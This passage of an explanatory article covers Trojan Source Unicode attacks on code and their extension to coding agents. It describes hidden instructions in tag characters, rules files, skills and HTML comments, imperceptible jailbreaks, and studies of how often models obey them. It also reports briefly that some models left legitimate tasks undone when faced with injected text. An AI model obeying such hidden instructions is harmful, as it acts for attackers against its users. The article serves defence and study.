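Boucher and Anderson used this in three ways. They made a working `return` statement look like part of a comment, so a function stopped earlier than a reviewer would expect. They made text inside a comment look like working code, such as a check that the user is an administrator. And they made a string look shorter than it was, so two strings that looked equal compared as unequal. If someone used the second method on `find_user`, a reviewer would see the test for an unknown user, but Python would never run it.

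The attacker has to find an arrangement that is valid in its stored order and also looks like sensible code on screen, since a reviewer would notice scrambled text. In C and similar languages, hiding a `return` statement also leaves a clue, because the symbol that ends a comment appears reversed. Python has no such symbol, so the disguise looks more natural there.

An attacker may not need to submit a change to the project. The controls survive copying and pasting, so a programmer could bring them in with a code sample from a website.

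### Names that only look the same

Boucher and Anderson also described a variant that uses homoglyphs, characters that look the same but have different codes. The Latin capital H, for example, looks like a Cyrillic letter. An attacker can define a function whose name looks identical to an existing one, then call it where a reviewer would expect the original. This worked in 10 of the 12 languages. Rust's compiler also built the program but warned about the look-alike letter.

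These characters are in names, so removing every comment from a file would not remove them.

Deciding when a compiler should warn about look-alike names is hard. The GCC engineer at Red Hat wrote a trial version of such a warning but could not settle which pairs it should compare. Comparing every name in a program would flag many harmless single-letter variables that never appear together, but comparing only names in the same part of the program might miss some attacks. The warning was not ready for GCC 12.

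On the Trojan Source website, *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, Boucher and Anderson recommended warning about names that mix look-alike characters from different scripts. Leroy and Davis point out that programmers often have good reasons to mix scripts, as when a Russian programmer joins "HTTP" to the Russian word for "request". An attacker can also avoid the warning by writing a name entirely in Cyrillic letters that looks like a standard C function. Leroy and Davis recommend comparing whole names with each other. A compiler that knows which names are available at each point in a program can then warn only when a programmer could confuse two of them.

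### How a lexer can check for unclosed controls

The simplest defence against the bidirectional attack is to ban the control characters from source code, but a ban would also prevent their legitimate use in comments. Boucher and Anderson therefore preferred that compilers reject or warn about only those controls left open at the end of a comment or string.

A lexer can apply the rule as it reads the file.

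1. When it enters a comment or string, it starts an empty list.
2. When it reads an opening control, it adds that control to the list.
3. When it reads a closing control, it removes the most recent opening control of the matching kind.
4. At the end of the comment, string or line, whichever comes first, it checks the list.
5. If the list still contains a control, it reports the problem. If the comment or string continues on the next line, it starts again with an empty list.

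Suppose a line of C has a short comment crediting a colleague whose name is written in Hebrew, followed by an `if` statement. The programmer put an opening bidirectional control character before the name but forgot to close it.

| The lexer reads | Controls on the list |
|---|---|
| The start of the comment | 0 |
| The English words "Suggested by" | 0 |
| A control that starts right-to-left text | 1 |
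| The Hebrew name | 1 |
| The end of the comment | 1, so the lexer reports it |

Without a closing control, the right-to-left text continues past the end of the comment and can change how the `if` statement appears. If the programmer adds the closing control after the name, the list is empty when the comment ends and the lexer reports nothing.

The rule flags some harmless comments. When a comment runs to the end of its line, an unclosed control in it has no later code on that line to move. Leroy and Davis describe a tool that adds missing closing controls to source files but skips these comments by design.

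The rule also misses some deceptive code, though Boucher and Anderson say that closing every control makes it "impossible to distort legitimate source code" outside comments and strings. Unicode has invisible direction marks that influence the text around them and have no closing character. In one of Leroy and Davis's examples, a C++ statement with a direction mark in an apparently empty string does the reverse of what it seems to do. In another, which needs no invisible characters, a loop seems to run from the first letter of the Hebrew alphabet to the last, but the file stores the two letters the other way round, so the loop never runs.

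### How often would the rule raise a false alarm?

GitHub helped Boucher and Anderson look for unclosed controls in more than a billion public commits from January to mid-October 2021. The search matched 7,444 commits, and 98.8% of the results were false positives. Some came from badly formed text in right-to-left languages, and others from file paths with a control at the start. Boucher and Anderson suspect that programming tools inserted most of these characters automatically.

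Most programmers would rarely see a warning, because the search matched fewer than one commit in 130,000. That rarity could make the detector usable despite a precision of about 1%, which would normally be far too low. False warnings would mainly affect projects that use right-to-left text or the faulty tools.

The other 1.2% used techniques similar to Trojan Source, but Boucher and Anderson don't identify any of them as an attack on a real project. One was an example in a security tool that already checked for the trick. Others were obfuscated JavaScript programs, and obfuscation is not always malicious. Two came from recipients of the confidential disclosure who had tried the technique in public.

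The Rust project searched every version of every package ever published on crates.io, its public package site. According to the Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for rustc (CVE-2021-42574)* (2021), five packages contained the characters, and none used them maliciously. Both searches predate the public announcement, so they don't show whether anyone has used the attack since.

### What the toolmakers changed

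| Tool | What happens by default |
|---|---|
| GCC 12 | The compiler warns about unclosed controls but still builds the program |
| Rust 1.56.1 | The compiler refuses any file with a control in a comment or string |
| LLVM | The compiler gives no warning, but programmers can run checks in a separate linter, clang-tidy |
| Java and Go | The compilers do not check |
| GitHub | A warning appears on files that contain bidirectional text |
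| Visual Studio Code | The editor makes the controls visible |

GCC's warning, `-Wbidi-chars`, defaults to `unpaired`, which follows the rule Boucher and Anderson proposed. A stricter setting, `any`, reports every bidirectional control in the file and also covers direction marks. In a discussion of the *libcpp* patch, its developer explains that these marks have no closing character, so the list of open controls can't include them.

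The first version of GCC's warning was hard to understand because it included the suspicious line, which the screen rearranged just as it had in the original file. GCC 12 prints each bidirectional control character as a visible code, so the line appears in its stored order.

The early warning also flagged escape sequences, which are visible codes that stand for a character. If a string contains the escape sequence for a control character, the program produces that character when it runs. The source file contains only ordinary visible characters, so its display can't mislead anyone. A LibreOffice developer found the warning "unusable" for building that project. Polacek (2022), who had implemented the warning, replied that GCC would probably have to ignore escape sequences. Otherwise, GCC would have warned programmers for using the alternative that Boucher and Anderson recommended.

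Rust went further than the proposed rule. By default, its compiler rejects any of nine bidirectional control characters in a comment or string, even if the programmer has closed them properly. The nine don't include direction marks. The Rust team recommends escape sequences to anyone with a legitimate use for the rejected characters. This works in strings but not in comments, where nothing converts an escape sequence into the character it stands for. So a programmer whose Hebrew comment needs one of these characters to display correctly must turn off the check or reword the comment.

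LLVM's developers put their checks in clang-tidy because they worried about slowing down the compiler. The Java team considered the attack a problem for code editors, not for the language.

GitHub's warning (*Warning about bidirectional Unicode text*, 2021) does not block anything, so programmers who used the characters on purpose can ignore it. In 2025, GitHub extended the warning to other hidden text, which AI in particular may interpret differently from what people see (GitHub, 2025).

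Visual Studio Code, a widely used editor, responded over several releases. *October 2021 (version 1.62)* (2021) made bidirectional controls visible. *November 2021 (version 1.63)* (2021) added highlighting for uncommon invisible characters and for characters that look like basic Latin letters and symbols. According to the release notes, this highlighting relies on heuristics and can't detect every deception. By *February 2022 (version 1.65)* (2022), the developers had made the highlighting depend on context to reduce false positives.

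### Should the compiler check at all?

Boucher and Anderson wanted compilers to check for deceptive code by default, to protect people whose editors and review sites do not. They compared this to the warning most C compilers already give about `gets`, an unsafe standard function. Red Hat's engineer similarly saw the GCC warning as extra protection in case deceptive code got past the earlier checks.

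Russ Cox, then the Go project's technical lead, argued against fixing the problem in compilers on the day of the disclosure. In *On “Trojan Source” Attacks* (2021), Cox pointed out that compilers are not the only programs that act on text files. Build tools, package managers and many other programs read configuration files, which can also contain comments and strings. For example, Rust had fixed its compiler, but as far as Cox could tell, an attacker could still use the trick in the configuration file of Cargo, Rust's package manager. Fixing every such program would be endless work, while most teams use only one review tool and a few editors.

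Cox also thought the disclosure exaggerated the danger. People had published similar examples for Go, Rust, C++ and Ruby between 2017 and 2020. A project is exposed only if it accepts code from people it doesn't trust, and an attacker who can submit code can usually hide a malicious change more subtly. So a compiler that rejects a few characters might give programmers a false sense of security.

Cox is right that a check in one compiler leaves other files unprotected, but the check still protects the files that compiler reads. Cox also repeated a claim that any editor that colours comments differently from code would expose the published examples. Boucher and Anderson tested this and found that the results varied with the editor and the attack. Some combinations produced odd colours, but an attacker could test the target's usual editors and choose an attack that looked normal. They also doubted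 that most programmers would investigate a strange colour.

A good editor, by contrast, can display every kind of file safely, but only for people who use it, and a reviewer may read a change in an email or a terminal instead. Compilers and editors therefore protect against different failures, and a project can use both. It is harder to decide how strict the compiler should be, since a strict check makes some legitimate text difficult to write.

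### The cost to programmers who write in Arabic or Hebrew

Programmers who use these languages have trouble with how code is displayed even without an attack. Leroy and Davis take a line of C# that prints an error message and translate the message and one variable name into Hebrew. A program that displays the line as ordinary text splits the message in two and shows the function's inputs in the wrong order. The code still works but is very hard to read.

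Hebrew or Arabic letters alone can rearrange a line of code on screen. Bidirectional controls and direction marks are partly a remedy for this, so banning them leaves the problem in place and takes away a tool that programmers who use those scripts need. The ban barely affects programmers who write only in English. The engineer who worked on GCC's warning acknowledged an "Anglocentric bias" on this point. In GCC's own source code, characters beyond the basic Latin set appeared only in comments, mostly in contributors' names.

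Leroy and Davis therefore advise against prohibiting the controls. They recommend changing how editors display code:

1. The editor divides each line into pieces, such as names, operators, comment markers and the text inside a comment.
2. It keeps these pieces in a fixed order across the line.
3. It applies the bidirectional rules separately within each piece.

A Hebrew comment then reads from right to left, but nothing in it can change the displayed order of the code outside it. Visual Studio Code has displayed code in nearly this way since version 1.66.

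Terminals and email don't parse a language's structure, so they can't do this. For these, Leroy and Davis describe a conversion tool that inserts direction marks where the text would otherwise appear in the wrong order. It works fully only if the programming language allows such marks between tokens, as Rust and Ada do. They also suggest a warning when a control's effect crosses from one piece of code into another. GCC's default setting is close to this, since it lets programmers use the controls as long as they close them. Rust refuses the controls outright, which conflicts with this advice.

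Highlighting can also burden some programmers more than others. If an editor marks every character that resembles a basic Latin letter, a file written in Russian will be full of warnings, and Leroy and Davis expect its author to turn them off. Yet people who switch between keyboard layouts are the most likely to type a look-alike letter by accident, which causes an error they can't find by reading the code.

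### Who patched and who declined

Boucher and Anderson sent their first reports on 25 July 2021 and gave recipients 99 days to prepare before publication. All 19 companies and organisations they contacted confirmed receipt, and nine committed to releasing a patch. Eleven ran bug bounty programmes, and five of those paid bounties, which averaged about $2,246.

Code-hosting sites responded most consistently. GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket had displayed the deceptive code as an attacker would want, and all three made changes. About half of the compiler maintainers had patched their compilers or promised to by the time of the paper. Rust released its fix on the day of the announcement. GCC's developers posted a patch that day and, according to GCC's *Implement warning for Unicode bidi override characters [CVE-2021-42574]* (2021), added it to the main version of their code on 17 November. The release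 that included it was due the following spring.

Many recipients could reasonably say the fault lay elsewhere. The Rust team described the problem as "not a flaw in rustc", its compiler, even as it released a fix. MITRE, which helps maintain a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, filed both variants against the Unicode standard: CVE-2021-42574 for the bidirectional attack and CVE-2021-42694 for homoglyphs. The Unicode Consortium added its own account to the first entry. In that account, recorded in Debian's *CVE-2021-42574*, the consortium points out that Unicode's rules already allow software to adapt the display of program text and avoid misleading reordering.

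Linux distributors also disagreed about how serious the problem was. Ubuntu's *CVE-2021-42574* (2021) lists a severity score of 8.3, or "High", while Debian marks the issue as "unimportant" for its Rust package.

Boucher and Anderson found that organisations tended to close a report quickly if it didn't match a familiar type of vulnerability. Reports that named a specific product at risk worked best. A CVE number would have made the reports more credible, but the affected supplier normally requests one. No supplier considered the flaw its own, so the researchers eventually had to go to MITRE, which issued the numbers on 18 October, two weeks before publication.

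## Which Trojan Source defences carry over to coding agents?

Trojan Source worked because, as Boucher and Anderson put it, "human viewers and compilers see different logic" in the same file. A coding agent gets the compiler's version because the tool that opens a file passes the stored characters to the model without applying Unicode's display rules. If an attacker made part of a comment in `find_user` look like a working test for unknown users, the agent would receive the test inside the comment, so it would have the information it needs to notice that the function no longer checks anything.

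Invisible text in a comment has no effect on the compiled program because the compiler discards comments, but a model reads them and may follow the text as an instruction. The danger for an agent is that the model receives something different from what a person reviewed. The attacker no longer has to find an arrangement of characters that both compiles and looks sensible.

### How tokenizers handle invisible characters

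A language model's tokenizer, which splits text into the model's tokens, doesn't enforce a grammar as a lexer does. It generally turns a character into one or more tokens even if a screen wouldn't display it.

In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) give an example in which an invisible character after each letter of "the" turns the word into six tokens, three for the letters and three for the invisible characters, so the model never receives the usual token for the word. In *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) added the same kind of character to questions, which looked unchanged on screen but got past the safety training of four models.

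Other invisible characters can spell out a message. Unicode's tag characters were originally meant to mark the language of a text, according to AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, and some emoji still use them. They mirror English letters, digits and punctuation, but almost no font draws them. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) notes that several leading models tokenize them as ordinary text and follow instructions written in them. The security researcher Riley Goodside demonstrated this on ChatGPT in January 2024, as Robust Intelligence (2024) recounts.

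Whether a character is invisible depends on the program that displays it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of 235 control and formatting characters had no visible effect when tested in a terminal, a text document and a data file. Some of those 130 may still show up in other editors or browsers.

### How well do models cope?

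In *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, an early test on code, Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024) asked three OpenAI models whether each of 300 JavaScript programs matched its description. The right answer was always "Yes". They then altered the programs with bidirectional controls, invisible characters, backspaces or look-alike letters, without changing how the programs looked. Two versions of GPT-3.5 got worse as the number of altered characters grew. GPT-4o answered "No" almost every time, even at the lowest level of alteration, and gave the right answer in 51 of 6,000 trials.

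The researchers suspected a built-in safeguard, but the one-word answers included no reasons. "No" was also a defensible answer. In the bidirectional test, for example, the file stored part of the program backwards, so a JavaScript engine would presumably have rejected it.

Newer models can often read through the interference. Zhuo and colleagues put invisible characters after every character of school arithmetic problems.

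| Model | Unaltered | One invisible character after each | Three after each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 95.6% | 57.5% | 2.2% |

Splitting words into letters caused little of the drop in accuracy. When the researchers fed the larger Qwen3-32B one letter per token with nothing inserted, it still solved 93.0% of the problems, compared with 95.6% normally. The invisible characters were the main obstacle, and their effect was worse in longer texts. Adding a long, irrelevant introduction before each problem lowered accuracy from the 57.5% in the table to 22.3%. Source files are often longer than those texts, though few would have an invisible character after every letter.

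These experiments measured whether a model could still understand the visible text, whereas *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured whether models would obey hidden text. Each of 30 trivia questions contained an invisible instruction to give a particular wrong answer. Graves used two kinds of invisible encoding and varied how much the system prompt revealed about them, from nothing to full decoding rules. Some runs gave the model a tool for running Python.

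| Model | Obeyed without the tool | Obeyed with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool made such a difference because the models could write a short program to decode the characters. Coding agents nearly always have a tool like this. But the percentages combine all levels of hint, including decoding rules in the system prompt, which someone who can only plant text in a file can't add. With no hints, models obeyed at most 1.1% of the time without the tool and at most 11% with it. The hidden instruction was also harmless, so the test doesn't show how often a model would carry out a damaging one.

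Each encoding's success rate varied between companies' models. With the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 always obeyed instructions in tag characters, while GPT-5.2 almost never obeyed those but obeyed about 70% of instructions in the other encoding. A project that tests its defences on only one company's model could therefore miss a weakness in another's.

### Hidden text in files that agents read

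In March 2025, *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) described how hidden characters in a rules file, a kind of instruction file, could lead either coding assistant to add malicious code to a project. The characters included bidirectional markers and zero-width joiners, according to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*. This was a security company's demonstration, whereas GlassWorm, which researchers discovered that October, was a real campaign with at least 35,800 installations, Knostic reports. GlassWorm used invisible characters to hide program code from scanners, not to give instructions to a model.

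Attackers can also target skills, the Markdown files that give an agent extra instructions for a type of task. For Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, a researcher added invisible instructions to a copy of a real security skill, and Claude Code followed them with automatic approval of commands turned on. When the researcher repeated the demonstration on 10 February 2026, Claude Code detected the invisible characters and refused, though it was unclear whether Anthropic had intended the change. A scan of two public skill collections found invisible characters but no sign of malicious instructions. By October, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) had reported malicious skills that concealed instructions, as part of a series that had analysed 35,878 skills.

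These cases don't show how common hidden instructions are. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched the README files of GitHub's two million most-starred repositories and found invisible characters in 1,777, or 0.09%. Almost all of the characters had legitimate uses, such as forming emoji or spelling Persian correctly. Only one README used them to hide an instruction for AI agents to praise a particular contributor's work.

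Of the 107 READMEs with hidden text aimed at AI, 105 used HTML comments. GitHub leaves these comments out of the displayed page for Markdown files and issues. They are still readable in the raw text, which an agent usually receives, but maintainers usually look at the displayed page.

Nakibly and Babo also searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and replies for HTML comments. They confirmed 2,281 items with hidden text meant for AI, of which 43 were attacks on somebody else's agent. More than half of the attacks targeted an agent that the project ran, such as one that sorts new bug reports. Most of the rest was benign, and two-thirds of the 2,281 items were messages from projects to their own agents. The search covered only hidden text, and the classifiers may have missed some of it, so the real number of attacks is probably higher.

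When the researchers replayed the 43 attacks against five models with simulated tools, the small GPT-5.6 Luna carried out all or part of eight, and the other four carried out none. Of those four, Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16, which stopped the attacks but also left the legitimate tasks undone.

### What each defence can catch

The defences that followed Trojan Source look for particular characters, so each one catches only some of these problems.

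| Defence | Reordered code | Message in invisible characters | Look-alike letters | HTML comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting unclosed controls | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Flagging invisible characters | Mostly | Yes, if the list is broad enough | No | No |
| Checking for mixed scripts | No | No | Sometimes | No |
| Showing hidden characters to reviewers | Mostly | Yes, if the program supports them | Sometimes | Only in the raw text |

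Rejecting unclosed bidirectional controls hardly helps an agent, because the agent doesn't read code from a screen. Tag characters don't come in opening and closing pairs, so a hidden message made of them passes the check. Rust's stricter rule also misses them because it covers only bidirectional controls. Both rules are still worth keeping for people who review code, including code an agent wrote.

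Flagging invisible characters carries over better, but tools have to flag more than bidirectional controls, as GitHub's warning has since 2025. If a tool flagged every invisible character, though, almost all its warnings would be false alarms, as the 1,777 READMEs show. Embrace The Red's scanner therefore gives its most serious warnings to long runs of tag characters, since emoji normally contain only a few.

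Deleting the characters instead of flagging them can damage legitimate text. Graves warns that removing every zero-width character would corrupt text in Indian scripts and break some emoji, and recommends targeting the patterns that hidden messages use. Like bans on bidirectional controls, blanket removal would mainly harm people who don't write in English.

Checks for mixed scripts may matter more for agents than their access to the stored characters suggests, because models tend to read a look-alike letter as the one it resembles, even though they could in principle tell the two apart by their codes. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that popular models did this with many look-alikes but failed to recognise others. Reading a look-alike this way helps a model answer an exam question. In source code, however, two names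 that look the same can belong to different functions, and a model that treats them as one repeats the human reviewer's mistake. The study didn't test code, so this risk is an inference.

Boucher and Anderson's advice on mixed scripts concerned the names of functions and variables, but a look-alike character can do harm elsewhere. In 2025, a contributor to the download tool curl replaced one letter in a proposed change with a look-alike. No reviewer or automated check noticed, according to Slashdot's *Curl Warns GitHub About 'Malicious Unicode' Security Issue*. In a web address, such a swap can send users to a different site, as heise online's *New attack scam on GitHub and Co* points out. The curl project now automatically checks the characters in every file. This is practical because most of its files contain only basic English characters, but a project with comments in Russian would need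 a more selective check.

The Trojan Source website also recommends that editors and code-hosting sites visibly mark bidirectional controls and look-alike letters. This defence carries over when a person reads the text before the agent does. But an agent that sorts new issues may read an issue within seconds of its being opened, before any maintainer does. Even later, a maintainer who reads only the displayed page won't see an HTML comment. In November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo had found were still online and intact, some of them in issues that maintainers had closed.

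### Why a build-time check comes too late

Boucher and Anderson described compiler checks as the definitive defence, and controls in editors, repositories and build systems as protection until compilers added those checks. This ranking does not work for agents, because a compiler checks a file only when someone builds the program, and an agent normally reads the file before then to decide what to change. By the time the compiler rejects a hidden character, the model may already have requested a harmful command. The text also stays in the model's input, so it can still influence later steps.

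Compilers also never process issues, READMEs or instruction files, where the public cases occurred. Static analysers have a similar gap. According to *SkillGate* (2026), they miss malicious skills because they examine source code, and a skill is plain Markdown.

A build can still keep altered code out of a finished program. A check on proposed changes, like curl's, also protects agents that later read the main copy of the project, but it protects an agent reviewing the proposed change only if the check finishes first.

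Several published tools therefore check text before it reaches the model. The filter in GitHub's cloud agent removes hidden characters and HTML comments from user input, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. To explain why, GitHub gave the example in November 2025 of a maintainer who assigns an issue to Copilot without knowing it contains invisible instructions. GitHub also shows users which files supplied the agent's context.

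*SkillGate* describes a tool that classifies each skill before the agent can load it and blocks those that seem malicious. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes scanners that combine fixed rules with language model judges. It gives the highest risk rating to instructions hidden in Unicode. The judges can also assess what a text means, which a character check cannot do.

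Russ Cox objected to compiler fixes partly because far too many programs read text files for anyone to fix them all. Checking text as it loads also avoids this problem, because an agent receives files through a small number of tools, and the software around the model handles all of their output. But the filter has to cover everything those tools return. If it covers only issues, the agent can still read the same hidden text by printing a source file.

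### Using a lexer to label comments

A program that filters or labels comments must first find them, and a simple search makes mistakes. In Python, a hash character starts a comment, but a hash can also appear inside a string, such as the colour code `"#ff0000"`. A lexer can distinguish the two because it has to identify where each string and comment begins and ends. It also works on the stored characters, so a Trojan Source attack can't disguise a comment as code. Python's standard library includes a lexer, `tokenize`, that reports each comment and its position instead of dropping it.

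A tool that can identify comments can process them separately or withhold them, as the Copilot filter does with HTML comments and Thornton's two-pass review did in one pass.

Nakibly and Babo's detection tool, *ipi-scan*, also labels comments. It extracts HTML comments from GitHub text but skips those in code examples, where GitHub displays them. It then passes the hidden text to a language model between markers that identify it as data. It removes any imitation markers from the text, so an attacker can't make the data appear to end early. It puts information about who wrote the text outside the markers, where the writer can't change it.

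Even correctly labelled text was hard to judge. After the researchers removed template text, 1,019 items remained that the model had classified as attacks. Reviewers manually confirmed only 32 of these and found 11 more attacks that the model had put in another category.

In the replayed attacks, removing HTML comments stopped GPT-5.6 Luna from carrying out any of the hidden instructions, but on a real project it would also remove the messages that the project's own agents rely on. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend filtering by author, so that the tool removes hidden text written by outsiders and keeps text written by the project's members and bots. Such a filter can fail when the attacker is an insider. In one README they found, the project's lead developer had hidden an instruction for visitors' agents to buy a cryptocurrency.

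A lexer's labels also miss Python docstrings in source files, because the lexer treats them as strings. To withhold docstrings too, a tool would need to parse the program to identify which strings are docstrings.

Character checks cannot detect a false comment written in plain letters. "Returns None if the user is not found" contains no control, invisible or look-alike characters. If the function actually raises an exception, an agent that relies on the comment may write a caller that crashes, even when the lexer marks the comment's boundaries correctly and the editor displays every character correctly.
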